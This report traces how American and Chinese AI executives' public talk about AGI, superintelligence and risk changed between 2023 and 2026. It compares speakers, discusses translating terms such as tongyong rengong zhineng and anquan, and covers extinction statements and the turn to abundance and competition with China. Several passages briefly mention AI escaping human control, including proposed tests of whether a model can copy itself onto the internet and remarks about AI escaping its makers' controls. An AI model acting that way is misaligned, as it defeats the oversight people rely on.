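# How Chinese and American AI leaders' talk about AGI changed from 2023 to 2026

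## Who is speaking, what they mean by AGI, and how to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies in the United States and China spoke publicly about whether they meant to build it, when it would arrive and how dangerous it would be. What they said changed a good deal, and in different ways in the two countries.

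In 2023, American leaders warned that AI could cause human extinction. They then promised abundance and talked of beating China, and in 2026 many of them returned to warnings and asked for a slower pace. Most Chinese leaders first talked about applications, meaning useful products built on existing models. After DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, more of them named AGI or something beyond it as their goal, and in late 2026 several rejected the American call to slow down. Whether the two sides agree on more than they did in 2023 matters because rivals can hardly hold each other to rules about dangerous AI if they disagree about what the danger is.

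### The speakers

Six people do most of the talking on the American side.

- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei left OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and runs it.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London and led it, later under the name Google DeepMind, until August 2026.
- Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with it, and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.
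- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.
- Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which has put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

Hassabis is hard to classify because he is a Londoner whose lab belongs to an American company. He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* reported that he became the lab's chair and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, wrote that the reshuffle moved Google's AI leadership from London to California. "Based in London" therefore describes Hassabis's lab better before that date than after it.

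The Chinese cast is larger, and most of its members are less familiar abroad.

- Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and runs it.
- Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) runs Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group behind the Qwen models.
- Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, co-founded Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai.
- Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive.
- Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.
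- Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, a start-up that listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and runs it.
- Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the owner of WeChat.
- Robin Li co-founded the search company Baidu and runs it.
- Eric Xu is one of the rotating chairmen of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips.

In Chinese names the family name comes first, except where someone uses an English given name, as Wu, Li and Xu do.

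### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

The people on these lists mean different things by AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defined it loosely in an interview with Mercy Kuo as the ability of an agent to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Other people define AGI by performance rather than learning, and then it matters a great deal whether the machine has to match an ordinary office worker or the best physicist alive, and whether it needs a body. Amodei dislikes the term, but in January 2026 he predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months, as the writer Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments.

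Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Wu gave one of the clearest public accounts of how AGI and ASI relate in an autumn 2025 speech, which Chan (2026) quotes at length in *Does China care about AGI?*. Wu defined AGI as a system "with human-level general cognitive abilities" and called it a starting point, to be followed by ASI, which surpasses human intelligence and can keep improving itself.

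That last ability is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI writes the code and runs the experiments that produce a stronger model, which then does the next round of research faster. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* uses a stricter definition, under which the AI improves itself without human assistance. A company whose models write most of its code is already partway into RSI under the looser definition but may not have begun under Qian's.

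Qian writes that American labs mostly treat recursive self-improvement as the way to reach AGI. Wu, however, included self-improvement in the definition of what comes after AGI. Two executives who both promise self-improving machines can therefore be talking about different stages of AI development.

### Two Chinese terms that mislead translators

The standard Chinese term for AGI is tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". Hannas and Chang credit it to the researcher Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term. But tongyong is also an ordinary word for anything with general uses, so the phrase can equally mean general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task but need not match a person's abilities.

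The difference has led to two opposite accounts of Chinese policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that uses the phrase once, in a list of theories for mathematicians and computer scientists to work on. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates it as "common AI". Chan writes "AGI" but treats it as a passing mention. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the same phrase as evidence that the Communist Party had AGI in mind from the start. Chan's reading is safer, because one item in a list is weak evidence of the Party's intentions.

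The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, and *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, then explained it as the opposite of specialised AI, which does one kind of task. Chan infers from this that officials meant general-purpose AI. But the newspaper also equates the term with "strong AI" and describes a machine that generalises from one case to another as people do, which is fairly close to what an American executive might say.

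By March 2026 the modest reading of *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "general-purpose AI" had become harder to defend. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy up to 2030, the drafters encourage work on several kinds of AI while "exploring" paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In the next sentence they call for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) to develop alongside industry-specific ones. Qian concludes that they distinguish AGI from general-purpose models. Costigan disagrees and still translates the term as "general-purpose" AI, on the grounds that it describes what the tool is for without implying human-like intelligence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis of the plan's passages on AI, translates the term as AGI but cautions that it need not carry the English connotations.

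Qian has the stronger argument, at least on the narrow point. China already has dozens of general-purpose models on sale, so when the drafters wrote of exploring a path, they meant a path towards something they don't yet have. The sentence doesn't establish how close that is to AGI as Altman or Amodei means it.

Specialists at CSET also disagree about how to translate the Chinese term. One CSET translator prefers "general purpose AI", arguing in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system. Hannas and Chang say their team at CSET has studied thousands of Chinese documents and finds the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Both could be right about different documents. The ambiguity mostly affects readers of official texts. It is less of a problem with company leaders, since Liang used the English letters in a 2024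 interview ("Our destination is AGI") and Wu defined the term.

Anquan (安全) is harder to avoid because both companies and officials use it. The word covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), according to a translator's note to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), an industrial policy from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An American researcher may associate "AI safety" with a system that escapes human control, while a Chinese regulator may be thinking of a hacked model or a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer. Where the context doesn't make the meaning clear, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security".

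The word anquan can mean safety or security, and the difference matters for interpreting a pledge from December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a set of commitments on AI anquan. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project was not persuaded. Ten of the seventeen companies had also contributed to anquan standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. Those standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first.

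Context sometimes suggests the other reading. In July 2024 Party leaders called for an oversight system for AI anquan in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. They addressed concerns about AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though exactly which ones remained unclear.

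### Six questions for comparing any two speakers

"Attitude to AGI" is too coarse a thing to compare. A speaker's position breaks down into answers to six questions.

1. What is the goal? It may be useful products, AGI or superintelligence.
2. How near is it? According to the news story *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), Li once put AGI no earlier than 2034, at a time when Musk was forecasting 2026.
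3. By what route does it come? Some speakers expect AI to automate AI research. Others think a machine must learn from the physical world through a robot body, an approach that goes by the name embodied AI.
4. What could go wrong? Answers range from lost jobs and criminal misuse to the permanent end of human control.
5. Who is the rival? It could be another company, another country, or nobody in particular.
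6. What should be done? A speaker might want to speed up, slow down, publish models openly, or hand the decision to governments.

People often change their answer to one of these questions but not the others. Wu's description of superintelligence as a destination doesn't by itself show whether Wu fears it. The answers also affect each other. Part of the eight-year gap between Li's and Musk's forecasts could come from different definitions of AGI, and a forecast without a definition is very hard to check.

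Change between two sides can take three forms. To illustrate them, suppose Ann runs an American AI company and Bo runs a Chinese one.

Convergence means that the gap between two speakers' positions on a question shrinks. Suppose that in 2023 Ann expects AGI in five years and Bo expects it in twenty-five. If by 2026 Ann says three years and Bo says six, the gap has fallen from twenty years to three. This counts as convergence even though Bo's estimate changed much more than Ann's.

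Divergence means that two leaders' positions move further apart. In 2023, for example, Ann and Bo might both want governments to test powerful models before release. By 2026, Ann might also want officials to have the power to halt a training run, while Bo might want no compulsory tests.

In a crossing, two speakers swap positions. For example, Ann starts out publishing her models for anyone to download while Bo keeps his private, and by 2026 Ann's are private and Bo's are public. A crossing is easy to miss because the gap between them is the same size at the start and the end, so nothing seems to have changed, and halfway through they seem to agree.

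### How far to trust what they say

All of this evidence comes from public statements, usually made to audiences the speakers wanted something from. Qian points out that Zhang described Zhipu's path to AGI in an interview just before the company went public, and thinks Chinese executives talk about AGI for a mixture of reasons, including commercial positioning and a wish to sound in step with the state. Costigan observes that the heads of the big US labs also stand to gain, whether they meet or miss their AGI forecasts, and that markets move when they speak. Statements made with an agenda can still be useful evidence. Qian gives more weight to ideas that recur among company founders, university researchers and state-linked scientists, because those groups have different interests.

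People can also use the term "AGI" without meaning much by it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian looked through a Chinese online handbook called "Way to AGI", which had drawn more than two million visitors, and found only two articles about AGI as a concept among hundreds of documents. Much of the rest was about making money from chatbots. Conversely, a company's failure to use a term is weak evidence that it lacks the ambition. MiniMax, for example, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but did not mention recursive self-improvement.

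The public record is also smaller for Chinese leaders than for American ones. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese business leaders were less eager, or less able, than American executives to shape public debate. One interview with Liang may have to represent a year or more of DeepSeek's thinking, while Altman or Amodei would have made dozens of remarks in that time that can be checked against each other. By February 2026, Chan wrote that Chinese company leaders spoke about AGI openly and often, so some of the apparent change in their views may be a change in their willingness to talk. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* also notes that founders' remarks often reflect a personal view rather than a company position, because many firms have no shared definition of AGI.

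Finally, a comparison depends on who counts as "China". Chinese company leaders, academics and officials say different things, and the academics have more influence on policy than their American counterparts do. (Tang, a professor and a founder, belongs to two of these groups.) In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist and not to be confused with Tencent's Yao Shunyu, co-signed a paper that listed human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI. If we compare that paper with American executives' warnings of the same year, the two countries seem to agree, but if we use an official Chinese plan for AI in factories instead, they seem to view AI very differently. Neither comparison shows how Chinese executives differ from American ones.

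## Before DeepSeek-R1: American extinction warnings and Chinese talk of applications

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told an interviewer that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, reported the remark alongside Altman's hopes for the technology. Altman continued to express both hopes and warnings throughout the spring.

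Altman set out his position at length on 24 February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The essay opens with the benefits of more abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. It later turns to the dangers, and says OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", although some people in the field thought them fictitious. Altman proposed releasing increasingly powerful models one at a time and learning from each, because he believed that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". A gradual transition would give people and governments time to adjust the economy and write rules. OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, Altman thought governments should know about training runs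 "above a certain scale".

Some readers doubted that he meant it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change superbly later. The comparison was fair, because OpenAI's essay did not commit the company to slow down by a given date or at a given level of capability.

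On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and outside experts would audit the results. Altman did not want the licences to burden small companies or open-source projects.

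Altman was vaguer about why such an agency was needed. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and only then did Altman say that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world".

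Two weeks later he signed a much blunter, one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with work against pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May, and Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed by that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three company heads, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, at the top of the notable signatories. It also noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

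The full list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes the heads of two smaller developers, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, as did a senior vice-president of Google, but the chief executives of Microsoft and Google aren't on the list. Elon Musk had signed a different letter in March, which asked all labs to pause training of the largest models for six months. Two co-founders of his new company, xAI, signed the extinction statement.

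The signatories thought the risk of extinction deserved the world's attention, but they didn't have to agree on how likely it was or on a remedy. We can't infer from a signature that someone would have accepted a law or a delay.

### Most Big Tech chiefs were unworried

The tech industry's extinction warnings in 2023 came mostly from three specialised labs and Musk. For *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction, and found that Musk was the only sitting Big Tech chief who had said outright that AI could end humanity.

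Satya Nadella told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He talked instead about a change possibly bigger than the industrial revolution, with abundance for all eight billion people. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. By April 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing due in the next year came close to posing such risks. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation but didn't address the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

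A couple of these men were less consistent than the quotations suggest. Huang also said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. In February 2023, according to a transcript that a reader posted under Lovely's article, Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and he wanted to start with uses where humans are unquestionably in charge. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology, which the programme's narrator then explained as meaning disinformation and fake images.

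Lovely uses this record to argue against a popular theory that executives talk about extinction to make their products look powerful or to draw attention away from present harms. If such talk served the industry, the biggest companies should have done the most of it, but they did almost none. This is a good argument against an industry-wide plot but a weaker one about OpenAI, because a licensing system burdens the leading lab less than a lab trying to catch up, and OpenAI in 2023 needed investors in a way that Apple didn't.

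The better evidence that Altman was sincere is how early he started warning about AI. He wrote the line that Blumenthal later read out in a February 2015 essay, nearly a year before OpenAI formally existed. That June he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, though "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". It's hard to see what commercial motive he had for these warnings. His tone had begun to soften by November 2023, but the abundance he later promised was already in the first lines of the 2015 essay.

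### The regulatory chill in China

Chinese founders had recent reasons to avoid grand public claims. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded. Ant had been about to raise more than $34 billion, then a record. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months afterward.

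The regulators then turned to the rest of the industry. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. In July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed in New York. That same month the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry within weeks. An executive who watched this could reasonably conclude that talking about helping the economy was safer than talking about remaking civilisation.

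The campaign was winding down by July 2023, when regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. That same month, the Cyberspace Administration issued some of the world's first government rules for generative AI (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Companies had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. By early 2024, Chinese developers had more than 200 large models on the market, but the government had approved a little over 40 models and related applications, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI*.

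How far this history shaped talk about AGI is hard to measure, because a founder who bites his tongue leaves no record of it.

### A hundred models and few applications

Chinese companies kept building models despite the chill. Beijing blocked OpenAI's and Google's services, which left the domestic market open to local companies. The Information reported in 2023 that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups were developing their own models. Chinese media called this the war of a hundred models. Robin Li of Baidu counted 238 by October 2023, up from 79 in June, in a speech that Deng (2023) reported in *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*.

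Li gave that speech in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023, and he repeated its argument for the next year. He compared large models to operating systems. A country needs a few of them, he said, but the money and the usefulness come from the programs that run on top, as they did with smartphones. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said, and he asked the government for policies to encourage the applications.

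Baidu had released its latest model, Ernie 4.0, a month earlier. If everyone else had taken Li's advice, they would have stopped competing with Baidu, and some would have become its customers.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li told Chinese developers to compete on applications rather than model technology, as Liu (2024) reported in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*. He chose modest examples, saying that a model could handle an express delivery order in 19 seconds instead of three minutes and that AI was generating about 30% of Baidu's code. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI model glut is a 'significant waste of resources'*, he complained that the hundred-odd competing models had wasted resources, "particularly computing power". Chen (2024) reported in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*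 that he mocked the constant announcements of epic updates and asked where the practical uses were.

At a talk in Paris in May 2024, NBC Bay Area reported, Li said AGI was more than ten years away, while others were predicting two years or five. He said the best models were far from human intelligence and "we don't know" how to reach it. He feared that AI was improving too slowly. He also said American and European companies were chasing the most powerful model, while China, in Fan's (2024) report of the same talk, took "more of an application-driven approach". Li has kept to this view longer than most, and in an interview with Campbell (2026) he was still contrasting Chinese pragmatism with an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

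Other people with money at stake agreed with him about applications. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded the start-up 01.AI in March 2023. A year later he complained that too many model companies belonged to researchers "who care only about making a great model", and said the "science fair phase needs to end". *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Lee expected investors to start asking about revenue and break-even dates. He held up Huawei as an example because it took an obscure coding technique by a Turkish researcher and put nearly all its effort into selling it.

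Allen Zhu (Zhu Xiaohu) of the venture firm GSR Ventures said in early 2024 that he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately". He had backed no Chinese companies focused on large language models in 2023, and attributed other funds' investments in them to fear of missing out. Lu Zhiwu, a professor in Beijing who advised an AI start-up, complained instead that investors "always ask me how to make money and how to beat Big Tech".

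Lee expected AGI but thought selling software was the sensible thing to do in the meantime. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) reports that in a December 2024 talk, he predicted a shift from foundation models to applications in 2025 and AGI in about seven years, around 2031.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot said AGI anyway

Liang Wenfeng was almost unknown outside Chinese finance when he gave the Chinese business outlet Waves an interview in May 2023. DeepSeek was a few weeks old. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had decided to build large models, and the interviewer asked whether they would be for finance. "We're going to do AGI," Liang replied, in the translation of Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He said DeepSeek would do research rather than rush into applications, partly to test a conjecture that human thought is essentially a process in language, in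 which case a language model might become something like a human mind.

He said that basic research had a very low return and that venture capitalists wanted to make money from products and exit their investments. High-Flyer could pay for the research itself. It already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, when no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 advanced processors.

Waves interviewed Liang again in July 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* has the interview in English. He was still aiming for AGI, which he said might take "two, five, or ten years" but would come within our lifetimes. He was betting on mathematics and code, models that handle images as well as text, and natural language. He liked mathematics and code because a machine can check the answers, so a model might teach itself to a high level, as programs had done with the board game Go.

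Liang also explained why he was redesigning models when most Chinese companies copied the structure of Llama, Meta's open model. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get an equal result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. A company that only wants to ship a product can accept that inefficiency, but one that wants to scale up to AGI can't, particularly when it struggles to buy chips. DeepSeek's new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design needs.

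Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI was nearly as direct. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* contains translations of two long conversations from around the start of 2024, one with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News. Yang told Zhang that AGI was "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" and that he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years. He thought models a couple of generations later would improve themselves without human data. But he wanted to pursue AGI and products together. He wanted users' conversations with Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, to improve the model, and he thought a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. He also did not want to build a "Chinese OpenAI", because he thought any real AGI company would have to be global.

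When the sample includes Liang and Yang, Chinese leaders did not expect AGI later than Americans did. Yang's three-year forecast meant AGI in 2027, close to Musk's forecast of 2026, and Li's forecast of "more than ten" years was at the far end of a wide Chinese range.

### Belief, politics or scarce chips

Liang said in 2024 that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and big companies thought the gap with America was too large and "opted to focus on applications instead". He blamed thirty years in which Chinese firms had made money from other people's inventions. On this account, the industry chose applications mainly because of doubts about what Chinese companies could do, and less because of doubts like Li's about whether AGI was possible. Liang was describing his competitors, though, and his explanation flattered DeepSeek.

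Computing power mattered. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. Lee wanted 01.AI to be diligent about saving processors, and Li's complaint about waste was partly about chips. But the shortage alone doesn't predict which leaders talked about AGI and which about applications. DeepSeek aimed at AGI despite the shortage, while Baidu, a far bigger company, recommended delivery software.

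The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation based on chip export controls either. Tencent News describes a Chinese industry that talked mostly about AGI in the first half of 2023 and turned abruptly to practical uses around the middle of the year. The first controls came before the excitement about AGI, and the tighter ones came after it had passed. Fear of the state fits the timing somewhat better, since the generative AI rules came out that July. But those rules applied to services for the public, so they burdened applications at least as much as research. Liang and Yang also talked about AGI in the Chinese press without any visible penalty.

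Investors' mood did change in mid-2023. Yang said Moonshot had about one month early that year to raise its first money, and that by April it would have been too late. After that, a founder had to explain how the company would make money, unless he had a hedge fund, as Liang did. Research companies that offered only a model found few backers. Moonshot raised over $1 billion in early 2024 while still talking about AGI, but it had a popular product. So the focus on applications looks mostly like a commercial judgment. The shortage of chips added to the pressure, and the government welcomed talk about industry.

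### Chinese names under the extinction warnings

Politics may better explain why Chinese executives said very little about danger. The day after the extinction statement came out, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the Chinese signatories. The organisers' list also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor in Beijing, and the China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company. Ya-Qin Zhang had been president of Baidu until 2019, but none of the known Chinese signatories was running a company that built large models.

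Zeng was the most outspoken of them. He also signed the letter asking for a pause, and he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.) An academic could evidently say such things in public without losing his job.

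The absence of Chinese executives from the statement is weak evidence of their views, because an American non-profit produced it and there is no public record of which Chinese company heads it approached, if any. Their own words are better evidence. ChinaTalk noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. When an interviewer asked Yang about AGI's ultimate effect on society, he talked about productivity and about people having more time for a spiritual life.

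It is fairer to compare American and Chinese leaders who ran similar companies. Nadella and Li both ran large listed businesses, and both played down AGI and talked about products, so there was little national difference between them. Altman and Liang both ran labs and named AGI as the goal, but they talked about its dangers very differently. Altman said publicly that the technology he was building might kill everyone, and Liang did not.

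Among Chinese AI leaders, Zhang Peng of Zhipu came closest to the American warnings. In March 2024 he signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. It warns that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, as a signatory. The newsletter AI Safety in China found this notable because neither man had voiced major concern about such risks before, but it added that the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

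Zhang later also signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute checked for its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), no one in the corporate leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business had signed the call.

Seventeen companies used milder language in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of December 2024. They promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, in a clause that also mentions bias and discrimination.

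## 2024 to 2025: American leaders turn to abundance and competition with China

In February 2024, Sam Altman was still saying that AI would probably be great but that people had to be careful not to destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). By that autumn, the warning had nearly disappeared from his published writing. Over the next year, he and other American leaders wrote at length about cures, wealth and free time, and told Washington that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

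American AI leaders cite abundance when they tell the public why AGI is worth building, and competition with China when they tell the government why Americans should build it soon and with few restrictions.

### The abundance essays

On 23 September 2024 Altman posted an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, on his personal website. He predicted "massive prosperity" and thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, or around the early 2030s. He argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had worked, that it kept getting better as developers added computing power, and that "we will solve the remaining problems".

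Altman admitted that AI would disrupt the labour market. He also warned that if the world built too little infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fought wars over and rich people kept for themselves. To prevent this, he proposed more chips and energy, which OpenAI also badly needed. He had signed the statement on extinction sixteen months earlier, but Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he didn't try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

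The following month, Amodei made his case at about ten times the length in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described an AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026.

To estimate how much all that intelligence would help, Amodei borrowed the idea from economics that adding more of one input does little good when another is in short supply. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing from extra pilots. The benefits of intelligence have similar limits, because cells grow at a fixed speed, data may not exist, and clinical trials have legal requirements. He still expected large gains in biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year drives more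 than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make these discoveries, years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If skill is the bottleneck, more skilled researchers should speed up progress at least tenfold. He guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten.

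Amodei also explained in the essay why he had said so little about AI's benefits before. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits whatever he said, whereas people could still change the risks, so talking about risks did more good. He also worried about sounding like a propagandist for his own company. He now thought that fear alone would not motivate people, but he expected to go on talking mostly about risks.

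Altman was more confident about timing in his next big essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He expected feedback loops to drive this. AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Robots would eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. He wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would get rich so quickly that it could afford new policies to address the losses.

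Altman described the best path forward as first solving the alignment problem, meaning getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widespread. But his example of misalignment was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. His February 2023 essay had also opened with abundance, but in it he had called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. In 2025 he left out that call and asked for a conversation about the "broad bounds" within which people could use AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

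Mark Zuckerberg had never signed an extinction warning, so *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, marked a change in his ambition more than his mood. He wrote that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a personal version to help them pursue their own goals. He said that rivals, whom he did not name, wanted instead to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on a dole. In January he had argued that spreading AI widely, through open models, was the best way to keep it under control. In July he promised to be careful about which models Meta made open, because he expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns.

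Sundar Pichai of Google told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out," Pillay reports in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Pillay she found it odd that leaders expected an AI brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody had thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape their controls. Her objection is fair against *The Intelligence Age* but less fair against Amodei, who thought such an AI might well escape.

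### Competition with China

American executives had been warning about China for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these warnings to 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance.

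Altman made the argument in public on 25 July 2024, in a *Washington Post* article titled *Who will control the future of AI?* He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead AI development and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, with "no third option". He asked for tighter security at AI labs, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports, and new international norms, which he still wanted to discuss with China. His position in the article was between the one he held in 2023 and the one he would present to the Senate in 2025.

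In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. A group of democracies would build AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. They would offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them, and countries that refused would face a much stronger military.

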